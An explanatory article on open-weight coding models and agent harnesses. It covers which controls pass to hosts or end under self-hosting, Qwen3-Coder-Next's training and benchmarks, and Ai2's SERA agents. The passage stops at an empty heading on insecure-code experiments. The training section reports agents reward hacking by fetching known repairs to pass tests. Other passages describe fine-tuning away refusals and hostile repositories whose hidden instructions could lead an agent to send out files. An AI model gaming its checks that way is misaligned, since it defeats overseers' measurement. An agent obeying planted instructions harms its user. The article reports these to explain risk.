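# Open-weight coding models and control over how their agents are used

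## What an open-weight coding model is, and what a provider controls

An open-weight coding model is an AI model that writes and repairs software and whose weights anyone can download. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, stored as a set of files. Anyone who has the files can run the model and change it. Alibaba, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Amazon have all published weights for such models. Other companies, including Anthropic, keep their weights on computers they control and sell access over the network.

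Programmers increasingly use these models as coding agents, which edit files, run commands and read the results in a loop until a programming task is done. An agent that can repair a program can also search one for weaknesses, so it matters who can watch the agent or stop it. A company that runs the model on its own computers can do both to some extent. Once it publishes the weights, some of that control ends and some passes to other companies, depending on how the parts of the agent fit together.

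### One failing test

Suppose an online shop is supposed to offer free delivery on orders of 50 euros or more. A programmer has written a test, a small program that checks the output of the shop's code against a known right answer, and the test for an order of exactly 50 euros fails. She tells a coding agent to fix it.

Her request goes first to the harness, the software around the model. The harness combines her request with standing instructions and a description of the available tools (run a command, read a file, edit a file), and sends this prompt to the model. A language model only produces text, so it cannot run the test itself; it can only return a request to run it. The harness runs the command on her computer, adds the output to the prompt (expected 0, got 4.90) and sends it all back. The model then requests the file with the delivery rule, and the harness supplies it. The model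 next requests an edit, from "more than 50" to "50 or more", and then another run of the test, which passes. Finally, the model returns a message with no tool request, and the loop stops.

*Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows a real session of this kind from Qwen Code, a harness built for Alibaba's Qwen models. OpenAI's harness, Codex, works the same way, and *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) notes that a model could make hundreds of tool requests before it returns its final message. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a model plus a harness. The distinction is often unclear from product names. For example, Claude Code is a harness, and Claude is the model inside it (*What makes a harness a harness*, 2026).

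According to *Inference after coding agents* (2026), the harness controls what happens on the programmer's machine, carrying out requests within the permissions the user has granted. Harnesses differ greatly in how much they check. Of the eleven whose source code Barbaste and colleagues read, Codex had the most elaborate controls: policy rules, a second model that reviews approvals, and a sandbox, meaning a walled-off area of the operating system. Bolin warns, however, that the sandbox covers only the command tool that Codex itself provides, so tools from elsewhere have to enforce their own limits. Mini-SWE-Agent, at about 100 lines of code, had the fewest controls. It halts a run that exceeds a limit on cost or number of steps and checks nothing else. Its scores on a standard set of repair tasks are in the same range as those of far larger systems, though the figures are self-reported and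 come from different models and dates. A model developer can therefore build careful permission checks into its own harness, but they won't constrain a user who picks another harness or writes one in an afternoon.

The computer that runs the model receives everything the model reads. Each request from Codex includes the conversation so far, with file contents and command output, or a condensed version once the conversation grows too long. The shop's delivery code and a record of every step therefore go to the company whose server runs the model, or stay with the programmer if the model runs on their own machine. Most of what a provider can control, and most of its customers' privacy worries, follow from this access.

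Model and harness also change on separate schedules. Ben Sghaier and colleagues held one model fixed and ran 35 successive releases of Qwen Code on 50 repair tasks. The share of tasks solved did not improve by a statistically significant amount, but later releases used nearly twice as many tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes). When users notice an agent getting worse, they usually blame the model. Users who store the weights themselves can rule out a change in the model, because the file stays the same until they replace it.

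### Open weights and open source

Most of these models are not open source, though companies and newspapers often call them that. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers usually publish the weights without the training data or training code. Open-source software also normally has a licence with few restrictions, whereas some open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama series, have restrictive terms. The report arranges models on a scale from least to most open: systems that outsiders cannot access at all, those they can use through an app or a programming interface, those with downloadable weights, and those whose weights, data and code are all public with no limits on use.

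An outsider who has only the weights can run the model, test it, and fine-tune it, which means training it further on new examples. Fine-tuning produces a derivative, a new model made by altering published weights. Without the training data and code, the outsider cannot repeat the original training or see what went into it. Those missing pieces hardly matter for control, because the weights are enough to run an agent, for good or harmful purposes, without the developer's knowledge.

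### From code completion to agents

In 2023, a code model was mostly a tool for completing code that a programmer had started typing. BigCode, a research collaboration led by Hugging Face and ServiceNow, published StarCoder that May, and Meta published Code Llama in August. Both could complete code at the cursor or write a function from a description. The programmer then ran the code and fixed any errors.

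Interest in agents grew with SWE-bench, a benchmark that takes real problem reports from public software projects and requires a working repair. SWE-agent then gave models special tools for viewing and editing files. By 2025 the large companies were selling agents as products, and OpenAI launched the command-line version of Codex that April. Ben Sghaier and colleagues cite a count of more than 456,000 pull requests (proposed changes to a shared codebase) that five leading agents submitted to over 61,000 projects within six months. Companies also released open-weight models in 2025. DeepSeek released R1 in January, and in August OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. The phrase "harness engineering" dates only from February 2026.

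During 2026, several developers that had kept a separate line of models for programming merged it into their general models. In April, the French company Mistral AI described its Medium 3.5 as a merger of instruction-following, reasoning and coding in one set of open weights. The model replaced the specialised Devstral 2 in Mistral's own coding agent, according to NVIDIA's reference page *Mistral Medium 3.5 128B*. Mistral also merged the Devstral line into the smaller Mistral Small 4. Among closed models, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* describes a general model that includes the coding abilities of GPT-5.3-Codex. GPT-5.3 had a coding version but no general reasoning version, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.4 Thinking and Pro*.

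The failing test suggests why the two lines converged. To repair the delivery rule, a model has to follow an instruction, work out from an error message what went wrong, and choose the next tool, and only one of the steps involves writing code. Models built for coding are also used for other work. Amazon built its open-weight model Ergo, released on December 2, 2026, for coding and agents. Mediasat's *Amazon releases Ergo, an AI model companies can run on their own* (2026) reports that the company's own examples include legal teams that use it to check documents against a set of rules. A model's label is therefore a poor guide to what people can do with it, and in practice any open-weight model that can keep the loop going is a coding model.

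### Three ways to reach a model

A user can access a model through the developer's service, through another company's servers, or by self-hosting, which means running downloaded weights on hardware the user owns or rents. The first two are forms of hosted access, in which a provider runs the model and the user sends it requests over a network.

Amazon sells access to Ergo through its cloud service Bedrock and its programming environment Kiro. Anyone can also download the weights from Hugging Face, the main public library of AI models, and Mint's *Amazon launches Ergo* lists several free programs for running them. Ergo is a mixture-of-experts model, which means each token uses only some of the weights, in this case 55 billion out of 1.1 trillion. The computer must still store all of them, so self-hosting Ergo takes at least four data-centre processors. Mistral Medium 3.5 is an example of a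 model available through another company, NVIDIA, which lists it in the reference for its programming interface.

Another company can also offer a closed model to customers, but the developer chooses that company and can set conditions in the contract. A company hosting an open-weight model needs no such contract, only a licence that permits what it wants to do. A user who rents a cloud machine and installs the weights on it is self-hosting, although the cloud company still knows who rents the machine and can end the rental. Some services fall between provider hosting and self-hosting. For example, Amazon SageMaker AI lets customers fine-tune and host Ergo themselves on Amazon's equipment.

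### The controls, and where they go

A developer that runs a model on its own service has several safeguards against misuse. It can check customers' identities before granting access, monitor requests for signs of abuse, filter the model's inputs and outputs, limit how many requests an account sends, and close accounts. It can also correct the model, return to an earlier version, or take it offline. According to Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, once the weights are public the developer can no longer update filters, revoke access, monitor usage or shut the system down for the copies.

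That is true of the developer, but companies that run those copies for paying customers have the same technical control over their customers that the developer once had. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint document from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) argue that identity checks and usage monitoring shift from the developer to the platforms that distribute a model and the firms that deploy it. When users host the model themselves, there is no such company in between, and nearly all the controls on the list are lost.

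| Control | Another company hosts the weights | The user self-hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | Pass to the host | End |
| Monitoring for misuse | Passes to the host, within its privacy terms | Ends, unless the user keeps logs |
| Filters on prompts and outputs | Pass to the host | The user can leave them off |
| Limits on request rates | Pass to the host | End; only the hardware sets a limit |
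| Closing accounts | Passes to the host, but the customer can move elsewhere | Ends |
| Updating the model | The host decides whether to adopt a new version | The user decides |
| Withdrawing the model | The host can stop serving it | Ends |

The middle column lists powers that a host has but may choose not to use. Competition probably discourages strict checks, since a customer turned away by one host can take the same model to another. Privacy protections also limit what a host can check. Mediasat reports that Amazon does not store customers' prompts or outputs when they use Ergo on Bedrock. Amazon could still block a request as it arrives, but it would have no stored conversations to search later for a pattern of abuse.

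A developer also can't fully control how its model is used through its own service. Tse and colleagues concede that the contrast with open weights is "less clean in practice". Some providers let customers fine-tune a closed model on the provider's servers, which can override the model's safeguards. Providers also see little of what customers do with the output. In the failing-test example, a provider would see the delivery code but would not know whether the shop existed. Hosted access is still valuable because it gives a developer a chance to notice misuse and a way to respond, though it is far from a guarantee against misuse.

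Every copy of the weights does come with one kind of safeguard, because developers train models to refuse harmful requests. Users can remove it by fine-tuning. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) reports that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. This takes skill, but a single competent team can remove the refusals and publish the modified model for everyone else to use. Anyone who fine-tunes or self-hosts Ergo takes over the controls and becomes responsible for their own security and data protection.

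### A release that nobody can take back

A developer can release the weights of a closed model at any time. Z.AI first offered GLM-5.3 to selected security partners, then offered it as a hosted model, and later released its weights. A developer cannot close a model again after releasing its weights, because nobody can recall the copies that others have downloaded.

Casper and colleagues illustrate the difference with two OpenAI models. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which ran on its own servers. Outside evaluators found the new version excessively flattering and inclined to encourage self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights users were downloading from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. If that model had shown the same fault, OpenAI could have published a corrected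 version and urged people to switch, but each user would have decided whether to do so.

Download sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can still delete a model's page. Bengio and colleagues consider this a significant barrier to casual misuse, since many people will not look for a copy elsewhere, but determined users will find one or will have kept their own. Developers can also lose control of closed weights if someone steals a copy, and the stolen model might be more capable than any a developer would have chosen to publish. As of December 2025, no such theft had been publicly confirmed.

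A developer that is unsure about a model has a reason to wait, because it can release the weights later but cannot recall them once they are out. In the meantime, researchers and smaller companies that would have used the weights have to do without them. The same permanence is also part of what customers want. A company that has stored a copy of Ergo can keep using it, within the licence, if Amazon raises its prices, closes the company's account or replaces the model with one that behaves differently.

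## Qwen3-Coder-Next: a coding model for local machines and servers

Many open-weight models are too large for any computer a single programmer would own. The Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba built Qwen3-Coder-Next with that limit in mind and published it in early 2026. It is a mixture of experts with 80 billion parameters (weights), but it uses only 3 billion of them for any one token. In the model card, the page that accompanies the download, Qwen describes it as a model for coding agents and local development.

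The model card lists the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute the model, including commercially. The licence text is missing from the download page, as noted in a Hugging Face complaint, *license_link points to a missing LICENSE file (404)*. That might matter to a company's lawyers, but it has not put many people off. The card showed about 1.2 million downloads in one month.

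### Training on tasks that a test can grade

Finished code can teach a model what programs look like, but not how to find a fault, try a repair and recover when the repair fails. To teach those skills, Cao, Chen and colleagues needed a very large number of practice tasks that a computer could grade without human help. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes two ways they produced them.

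The first method built tasks from GitHub pull requests that had fixed a reported problem. Each pull request supplies a faulty version of a program, a repaired version and a test. For every task, an agent built a container, which packages the program with everything it needs to run, and wrote a script to check solutions. The script had to distinguish the faulty version from the repaired one. This method produced 807,693 tasks from 52,960 code repositories.

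For the second set, the team used a language model or a fixed rule to insert faults into projects that already had working tests. They kept a fault only if it made the existing tests fail and undoing it made them pass again. This set has 851,898 tasks, about 170 per project. The "approximately 800K" tasks in the report's main text are only this second set, so the total is closer to 1.66 million. Either set could contain a task like the online shop's failing delivery test.

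The team started from Qwen3-Next, a general model, and trained it further on trillions of tokens. These were mostly ordinary code and text, including about 600 billion tokens of whole repositories, from which a model can learn how files depend on each other. The data also included transcripts of an older Qwen model with 480 billion parameters attempting the practice tasks in six harnesses, including Claude Code and Qwen Code. The team removed transcripts in which the agent failed, never finished or wrote a malformed tool request.

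After fine-tuning the model on example answers, the team trained four specialist versions, one each for web pages, the tool formats of different harnesses, single coding questions and long software repairs. The last two used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task, receives a score and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. For single questions, the score came from running the model's code against tests. For long repairs, it depended on whether the repair succeeded, with penalties for malformed tool requests and for running out of turns.

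A model can also learn to get round a test by copying the answer. The tasks came from public projects, so the correct repair was often available to download. The team had deleted the links to the online project from each container, but late in training the agents began to restore the links or fetch the project's history with other commands. The agents needed the network to install software, so the team left it on and blocked every command that contained both a repository address and a word such as "git" or "curl". The team later read through transcripts and found that the copying had effectively ended. The block was part of the training environment and does not come with the weights, so a user who wants a similar limit has to build it into their own harness.

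Finally, the team distilled the specialists into one model by training the fine-tuned version to imitate each specialist in its own field. Users download one model instead of choosing between specialists.

### How much memory the model takes

A weight stored at 16 bits takes up two bytes, and at 4 bits it takes up half a byte:

80 billion × 2 bytes = 160 GB

80 billion × 0.5 bytes = 40 GB

Real 4-bit files are somewhat larger because their makers usually keep a few sensitive parts at higher precision. A version by an outside developer, *Qwen3 Coder Next NVFP4 GB10*, takes 45.9 GB on disk. Unsloth, a company that makes software for running models locally, lists memory requirements of 46 GB for 4 bits and 85 GB for 8 bits in its *Qwen3-Coder-Next* guide.

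In each layer, the model uses 10 of 512 experts for each token, plus one that always runs. The next token may need different experts, so the computer has to keep all 80 billion weights available. But it reads only about 3 billion of them per token, which at 4 bits per weight is 1.5 GB instead of 40 GB. Reading weights from memory tends to be the slowest part of generating text on a small machine, so reading fewer of them makes the model usable there.

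The session itself also needs memory. In a standard design, every layer stores two sets of numbers for every token in the prompt. Qwen3-Coder-Next does this in only 12 of its 48 layers, and the other 36 keep a summary of fixed size. Going by the dimensions in the model card, each token costs

12 layers × 2 sets × 512 numbers × 2 bytes = 24,576 bytes.

At the maximum length of 262,144 tokens, this comes to 6.4 GB, compared with almost 26 GB if all 48 layers stored every token. The 4-bit model with a full session therefore needs about 52 GB, which barely fits on a computer with 64 GB of memory.

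By contrast, Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters. By the same calculation, it needs 5,600 GB of memory at 16 bits and 1,400 GB at 4 bits. According to OpenHands' *Open Models Are Closing the Coding Gap*, Moonshot recommends running it on 64 or more accelerators, the specialised processors that run AI models. Most people will therefore use Kimi K3 through a host and remain subject to the host's checks.

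So a model's size preserves some control after release, though perhaps not for long. In October 2026, Meta published Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters. The Free Press Journal's *Meta Releases Muse Spark Open, An 816-Billion-Parameter Open-Weight AI Model* reports that Meta and Apple got it running on two linked Mac Studio desktop computers.

### On one programmer's computer

The programmer starts by downloading the weights from Hugging Face, which can see the download and could refuse it. After that, neither Hugging Face nor Alibaba has any control over the file.

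She will probably choose a compressed, or quantised, version, in which each weight is rounded to one of a smaller set of values. Qwen publishes files from 4 to 16 bits, but anyone with the original can make others, and Unsloth offers 3-bit versions and smaller. These versions don't need anyone's approval, and no one can stop her from using them. Their quality is uncertain. Qwen notes on the page for its 8-bit version that the published scores come from the 16-bit model. Unsloth cites outside tests in which a 3-bit version came close to the 16-bit model on a code-editing benchmark. A 4-bit version beat the original in the same tests, but Unsloth admits this may be noise from too few runs.

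Next she needs an inference program, such as llama.cpp or Ollama, which loads the file and generates text from prompts. It accepts requests at an address on her own computer, in the format of OpenAI's programming interface, so harnesses written for hosted models can connect to it. Her prompts stay on her machine, where no outside company can read or block them. Ollama also sells access to large models in its cloud, as Raschka mentions in *Using Local Coding Agents*, so she has to check that the model she selected runs locally.

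Before installing Qwen Code, the harness, Raschka had another coding agent audit its source code. The audit found that Qwen Code asks for approval before running commands, unless the user switches to a permissive mode. It also found that Qwen Code can send session identifiers, tool-use information and the model's name to Alibaba's servers, even when the model runs locally. Users can turn this off with a few lines in a settings file. Raschka writes that Codex, Claude Code and Cline, another harness, have similar defaults, and that Claude Code is the hardest to check because Anthropic doesn't publish its source. An audit by a language model can miss things, but Raschka published the prompt, so anyone can repeat the audit on a newer version.

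Automatic updates also let the harness's developer change what the program does on the user's machine. Raschka turns them off and accepts that security fixes won't arrive automatically. Only the people at a local machine can stop an agent running on it, and if they dislike a change to the harness, they can keep the old version or switch to another harness.

### On a company's server

A company with many programmers would run the model on a shared server. The download works the same way, and Dell's *Qwen3-Coder-Next* page lists four combinations of server and NVIDIA processor that can run it. These servers have enough memory to run the model uncompressed, though the official 8-bit version roughly halves the memory it needs.

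The inference program will usually be vLLM or SGLang, which handle many requests at once. Qwen's example commands split the model across two processors. According to SGLang's *Qwen3-Coder-Next* guide, the operator also has to switch on a parser, which extracts tool requests from the model's text and passes them to the harness in a structured form. Each programmer then installs a harness on her laptop and enters the server's address.

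The company now has the same powers over its programmers that a hosted provider has over customers, such as reading prompts and switching the model off, but it has to set up those controls itself. The example programs from Qwen and Unsloth send a placeholder where a hosted service would require a secret key, so by default anyone who can reach the server can use the model, including strangers if the operator leaves it open to the internet. A company that would rather not run its own machines can find the same weights in Microsoft's Foundry catalogue, listed as *qwen--qwen3-coder-next*, but Microsoft would then be able to cut off the service.

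### What users gain and what they pay

Privacy is the clearest gain from self-hosting. With telemetry off, source code stays on machines the company controls, which OpenHands argues can be reason enough for regulated firms to self-host. OpenHands sells self-hosting software, so it has an interest in this argument, but the privacy gain follows from how the system is set up. Self-hosting keeps code from the model's provider but protects against little else. An agent that reads a hostile repository may find hidden instructions there and, if it has network access, could follow them and send files out. A local model is as exposed to this as a hosted one, and the user depends on the harness's approval prompts to catch it.

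OpenHands concedes that self-hosting on dedicated hardware is cheaper than paying hosted prices only at high volume. Raschka's habits are consistent with this. He already owns the hardware, so a local model costs him only electricity, yet he still does most of his work in Codex and Claude Code, partly because their subscription limits have been generous so far.

Unsloth promises that Qwen3-Coder-Next will generate at least 20 tokens per second if the 4-bit file fits in memory. With a smaller Qwen model that also has 3 billion active parameters, Raschka measured about 40 tokens per second on a Mac Mini and 30 on a DGX Spark, NVIDIA's desktop computer for AI work. He considers 20 to 30 enough for agents and close to what he gets from GPT-5.5 at its "high" setting.

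How long a task takes depends on the number of tokens processed as well as the tokens per second. One of Raschka's Claude Code runs produced about 4,500 tokens over 25 turns, which would take two and a half minutes to generate at 30 tokens per second. It also fed about 578,000 tokens into the model, mostly earlier messages and file contents sent again. Codex used far fewer tokens for the same tasks. The wasted tokens may raise a hosted customer's bill, and they make a self-hosting user wait longer. Cao and colleagues also concede that their model may need more turns than leading closed models on complex tasks.

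The work of maintaining a self-hosted model is easy to underestimate. On February 4, 2026, the developers of llama.cpp fixed a calculation error that had made Qwen3-Coder-Next repeat itself in loops. Unsloth rebuilt its files and told users to update the program and download the model again. Two weeks later, llama.cpp received another fix, for how it read tool requests. The provider of a hosted model would have installed both fixes, and few customers would have known. A self-hosting user who missed the notices was left with a worse agent and probably blamed the weights. A company that runs the model on a server also has to plan capacity and deal with outages itself.

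### Scores in different harnesses

Cao and colleagues tested Qwen3-Coder-Next and several competitors, each in more than one harness. Claude Opus 4.5 was Anthropic's leading model at the time. SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro are versions of the repair benchmark SWE-bench, and Terminal-Bench 2.0 consists of command-line tasks.

| Benchmark | Harness | Qwen3-Coder-Next | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
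| SWE-bench Verified | SWE-agent | 70.6% | 78.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Mini-SWE-Agent | 71.1% | 77.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified | OpenHands | 71.3% | 79.0% |
| SWE-bench Pro | SWE-agent | 42.7% | 51.6% |
| SWE-bench Pro | Mini-SWE-Agent | 38.7% | 50.2% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Terminus 2, XML format | 34.2% | 58.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Terminus 2, JSON format | 36.2% | 57.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Qwen Code | 25.8% | 51.7% |

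On SWE-bench Verified, Qwen3-Coder-Next is seven or eight points behind, but it roughly matches DeepSeek-V3.2, an open-weight model with twelve times as many active parameters that scored between 67.2% and 72.6%. Qwen bases its claim that the model performs like others with 10 to 20 times as many active parameters on these figures.

The benchmark is now much less trusted. In February 2026, OpenAI audited 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of those had faulty tests that reject correct solutions, and OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. In September, the research institute Epoch AI rated the benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified* (2026). Faulty tests lower scores and memorised problems raise them, and both effects may vary by model, so a gap of seven points is weak evidence of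 which model is better.

Qwen3-Coder-Next compares less well with Claude Opus 4.5 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, where it trails by 21 to 26 points. It solved 36.2% of the tasks in one harness but 25.8% in Qwen Code, Alibaba's own. Claude Opus 4.5 also did worst in Qwen Code, which suggests that the harness is responsible for part of the drop. Someone deciding whether a local model is good enough would learn more from a week of their own tasks in their own harness than from any single number in the table.

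### Working in other companies' harnesses

Each harness expects tool requests in a particular format. To change the line with the delivery rule, for example, some harnesses require a request in JSON, a common data format in which quotation marks and line breaks inside the code must be written with a backslash, as `\"` and `\n`. Others require the plain code between two labels. A model trained on only one format may write a sensible edit that the harness cannot read, and the repair then fails.

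The Qwen team trained Qwen3-Coder-Next on 21 request formats, many taken from other developers' models and harnesses, including DeepSeek, Kimi, gpt-oss and Cline. When the team increased the number of formats but kept the amount of data the same, the model's score on SWE-bench Verified rose. The team also measured how often various models produced correctly formatted requests in five harness formats. Qwen3-Coder-Next averaged 92.7%, just behind DeepSeek-V3.2 at 93.7%, while GPT-5.2 averaged 49.3%. The open-weight model GLM-4.7 scored 100% in one format and 0% in another. Qwen designed this test and did not name the harnesses, so the ranking deserves some caution, but the test's design is unlikely to account for differences this large.

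A model needs more than the correct format to work well in a harness. Cao and colleagues found that practice transcripts from one harness helped the model in that harness but transferred poorly to others. OpenHands makes a similar argument about Claude Code, citing engineers at the consultancy Thoughtworks who connected it to a Kimi model and concluded that it wasn't the best tool for the job. Raschka also expected a Qwen model to work best in Qwen Code, but the later model Qwen3.6 solved four of his five test tasks there and all five in Claude Code. It also did better in Codex than in Qwen Code. Five tasks are too few to settle the question, but together with the Terminal-Bench scores, they give little reason to think a Qwen model works best in Qwen's own harness.

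All this makes the harness an even weaker means of control, because users who want to avoid Qwen Code's checks probably lose little by switching to another harness. A developer could instead train a model to work in a single harness with strict checks, but that control probably wouldn't last long, since others could fine-tune the model to a new format. Unsloth says that one data-centre processor is enough to fine-tune Qwen3-Coder-Next.

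Harness makers have some control over which models their products accept. According to Raschka, OpenAI's graphical Codex app accepts only OpenAI's models, but the command-line version works with local ones. Claude Code has no comparable setting for local models, so Ollama provides the connection. If a company closed these routes, it would keep other models out of its harness, but people could still run Qwen's weights elsewhere.

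### Small open models in late 2026

Newer models have overtaken Qwen3-Coder-Next. By the middle of 2026, Raschka was using Qwen3.6 35B-A3B, a 22 GB download with 35 billion parameters. He thought the most interesting alternative of that size was North Mini Code, the first agentic coding model from the Canadian company Cohere. It has 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, and Cohere offers it through its own service and as weights under the Apache 2.0 license. North Mini Code matched Qwen3.6 on Raschka's five tasks, but in a separate five-question test of tool selection it got one question right and Qwen3.6 got three. Raschka considers such models good enough for many tasks but still worse than the leading closed models.

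Laguna S 2.1, from the American company Poolside, is larger and stronger. Poolside's *Introducing Laguna S 2.1* (2026) reports 70.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a newer version of the test whose scores can't be compared directly with those above. The company also published the full transcript of every trial in its final evaluation, so outsiders can check how the model reached its answers. The Next Web's *Poolside releases Laguna S 2.1* notes that the model runs on a single DGX Spark and trails the leading closed models by roughly 10 to 15 points on Terminal-Bench. Poolside sells mainly to government, defence and other regulated customers, who may accept that gap to keep their code in-house.

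The best open-weight models score higher still. Help Net Security's *Reflection's Beam trails top open models on coding tests* (2026) lists 88.3 for Kimi K3 and 90.6 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on the same test in October 2026, and 80.1 for Beam, a model whose weights the American company Reflection AI planned to publish that month. For anyone who wants to self-host, the memory sum matters as much as the score:

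| Model | Total parameters | Active per token | Weights at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Mini Code | 30 billion | 3 billion | 15 GB |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 80 billion | 3 billion | 40 GB |
| Laguna S 2.1 | 118 billion | 8 billion | 59 GB |
| Beam | 501 billion | 23 billion | 251 GB |
| Muse Spark Open | 816 billion | 42 billion | 408 GB |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 50 billion | 1,400 GB |

Qwen has also released a newer model for local use, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, with 125 billion parameters. Unsloth's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* guide says that it outperforms Claude Opus 4.6 and runs in 75 GB of memory. Unsloth had early access from Qwen, and the performance claim needs independent tests. The 75 GB figure is for the 1-bit version, which matches the original model's most likely next token only about 80% of the time. At 4 bits, the match rate is around 90% or slightly more, but the model needs 96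 to 114 GB.

### What Qwen tested before release

Neither the technical report nor the model card describes tests of whether Qwen3-Coder-Next refuses harmful requests, or of what it could do after being trained to stop refusing. The team may have run such tests and not published the results. The report mentions that the fine-tuning data included examples of "safety behaviors" but gives no measure of their effect.

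The Qwen3-Coder-Next report includes an appendix that measures the model's cybersecurity skill. On 53 Java tasks, the model wrote secure code without being reminded to more often than Claude Opus 4.5, scoring 61.2 against 52.5. It was much weaker at analysing threats, naming the right attacker in 8% of cases, compared with 29% for Claude Opus 4.5.

When it was released, Qwen3-Coder-Next was poor at spotting security flaws by reading single functions. In a test using pairs of nearly identical functions, one with a flaw and one without, it labelled both correctly in 0.88% of pairs, the lowest share of the five models tested. Cao and colleagues mistakenly present this as superior performance, apparently because they took a low number to be good. The model's overall accuracy on the same test was 48.3%, slightly worse than guessing. The test did not cover an agent that can run a program and try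 things out, and the appendix has no test of writing exploits.

Some later releases came with more safety training or reporting. Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training to make it harder to misuse when it runs without added guardrails, and Reflection AI planned to publish Beam's safety results together with the weights. The Qwen report's list of future work includes training on "vulnerability exploitation and capture-the-flag competitions", contests in which players break into practice systems. A later model trained that way would probably do much better on the flaw-finding test, but the Qwen report has no misuse results for comparison.

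## Research that needs the weights: open coding agents and the insecure-code experiments

Researchers may want to examine a coding model's internals or train a new model from it. Tse and colleagues argue that some of this work needs direct access to the parameters, which a hosted service does not give. They mean interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, and alignment research, which tries to make models behave as intended. Two lines of work test that argument. In one, a small team used other companies' open-weight models to build a cheap coding agent. In the other, several groups tried to explain why models trained to write insecure code start to misbehave on questions unrelated to code.

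### SERA and its training data

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit, released the SERA family of coding agents in January 2026. *SERA* (Shen, Tormoen and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of one researcher, two engineers and two advisers with 32 graphics processors. The team lacked the resources for reinforcement learning. They also wanted to avoid the containers and tests that Qwen's team had prepared for each practice task, because much private code has few tests.

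The method trains a small model to imitate the work of a larger one, called the teacher. The teachers were GLM-4.5-Air and GLM-4.6, two open-weight models from Z.AI. In the code for an online shop, for example, the process might start from the function that calculates the delivery charge. The harness tells the teacher that this function has a certain kind of bug, picked at random from a list of 51. The instruction is deliberately vague, and the bug may not exist. The teacher explores the code and changes something, often tidying it up rather than repairing it, then describes the change in a pull request. In a second attempt, the teacher sees only that description and the original code, and tries to reproduce the change.

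Other methods would now run tests. Shen and colleagues instead compare the lines in the two changes:

r = (lines of the first change that the second also contains) ÷ (lines in the first change)

If the first change has four lines and the second reproduces three of them, r is 0.75. Even this check mattered little. With up to 7,400 transcripts, models trained on perfect matches did about as well as models trained with no minimum overlap, and the team set no minimum when it trained its strongest model. The team argues that a failed attempt still shows how to search a codebase and turn an instruction into an edit. The difference was close to statistically significant (p = 0.066), so checking may help a little, and the team expects it could matter more for stronger models.

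The teacher model's written reasoning mattered far more. When Shen and colleagues removed it from the transcripts and left only the tool requests, the trained model's score on SWE-bench Verified fell from 41% to 23%. Providers of closed models often hide this reasoning from customers, which gave the team a practical reason to use an open teacher.

### What SERA cost and how it scored

Training SERA-32B, the strongest model, took 40 GPU-days and about $2,000, including data generation. Shen and colleagues estimate that an earlier reinforcement-learning system cost 26 times as much for equal performance, and an earlier method based on planted bugs 57 times as much. They also estimate that matching Devstral Small 2, a coding model from Mistral, would cost $9,000, while Ai2's launch post, *Open Coding Agents*, gives the figure as $12,000. These estimates come from curves fitted to the team's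 own training runs, and they exclude the cost of training the teachers and Qwen 3-32B, the open-weight model from which SERA-32B started. Ai2 could work this cheaply because Z.AI and Alibaba had already paid for that more expensive training and published the weights.

On SWE-bench Verified, with sessions limited to 32,000 tokens, SERA-32B solved 49.5% of tasks, about twice the 24.4% solved by Qwen 3-32B, the model it was trained from. Devstral Small 2 solved 50.0% under the same limit. With 64,000 tokens, SERA-32B solved 54.2% and Devstral Small 2 solved 59.1%. Both 64,000-token scores are well below those Qwen reported for Qwen3-Coder-Next. SERA-32B led models of similar size that also publish their data and code. The benchmark's faults make small differences hard to trust.

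### Adapting an agent to private code

A company can run the same process on its own code. It generates transcripts, keeps about 8,000, and fine-tunes Qwen 3-32B on them, at a cost of about $1,300. The resulting model runs on a single processor with 80 GB of memory. But if the company uses the teacher model through Z.AI's hosted service, it has to send its code to Z.AI. To keep the code in-house, it has to host the teacher too, which takes two to eight data-centre processors for GLM-4.5-Air.

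Ai2 supplies a small program that lets Claude Code use SERA by translating tool requests between them. Small differences in format can cause the model to get stuck in loops, such as repeatedly checking the same finished edit.

Shen and colleagues estimated the benefit by training separate models on three large public projects and testing each model on repair tasks from the project it was trained on.

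| Project | Adapted model, unfiltered data | Adapted model, best filter | Teacher (GLM-4.5-Air) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Django | 49.9% | 52.2% | 51.2% |
| SymPy | 46.7% | 51.1% | 48.9% |
| Sphinx | 32.3% | 37.1% | 43.5% |

The adapted Sphinx model scored six points below its teacher, so Ai2's post is too generous in saying that the adapted models consistently match their teacher and often beat it. Shen and colleagues themselves have low confidence that the adapted models match the teacher, because the error ranges overlap. The results also depended on filters that removed transcripts with long edits or long tool outputs. Without a filter, the adapted model trailed the teacher on all three projects, and the best filter differed between projects. Ai2 could use benchmark tasks to find the best one, but a company with few tests would have to guess.

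The team is much more confident that training on a project's own code beats training on general code, by about four points. Even this gain may not transfer fully to private code, because Qwen 3-32B's original training probably already included Django and the other two projects.

### Models trained on insecure code

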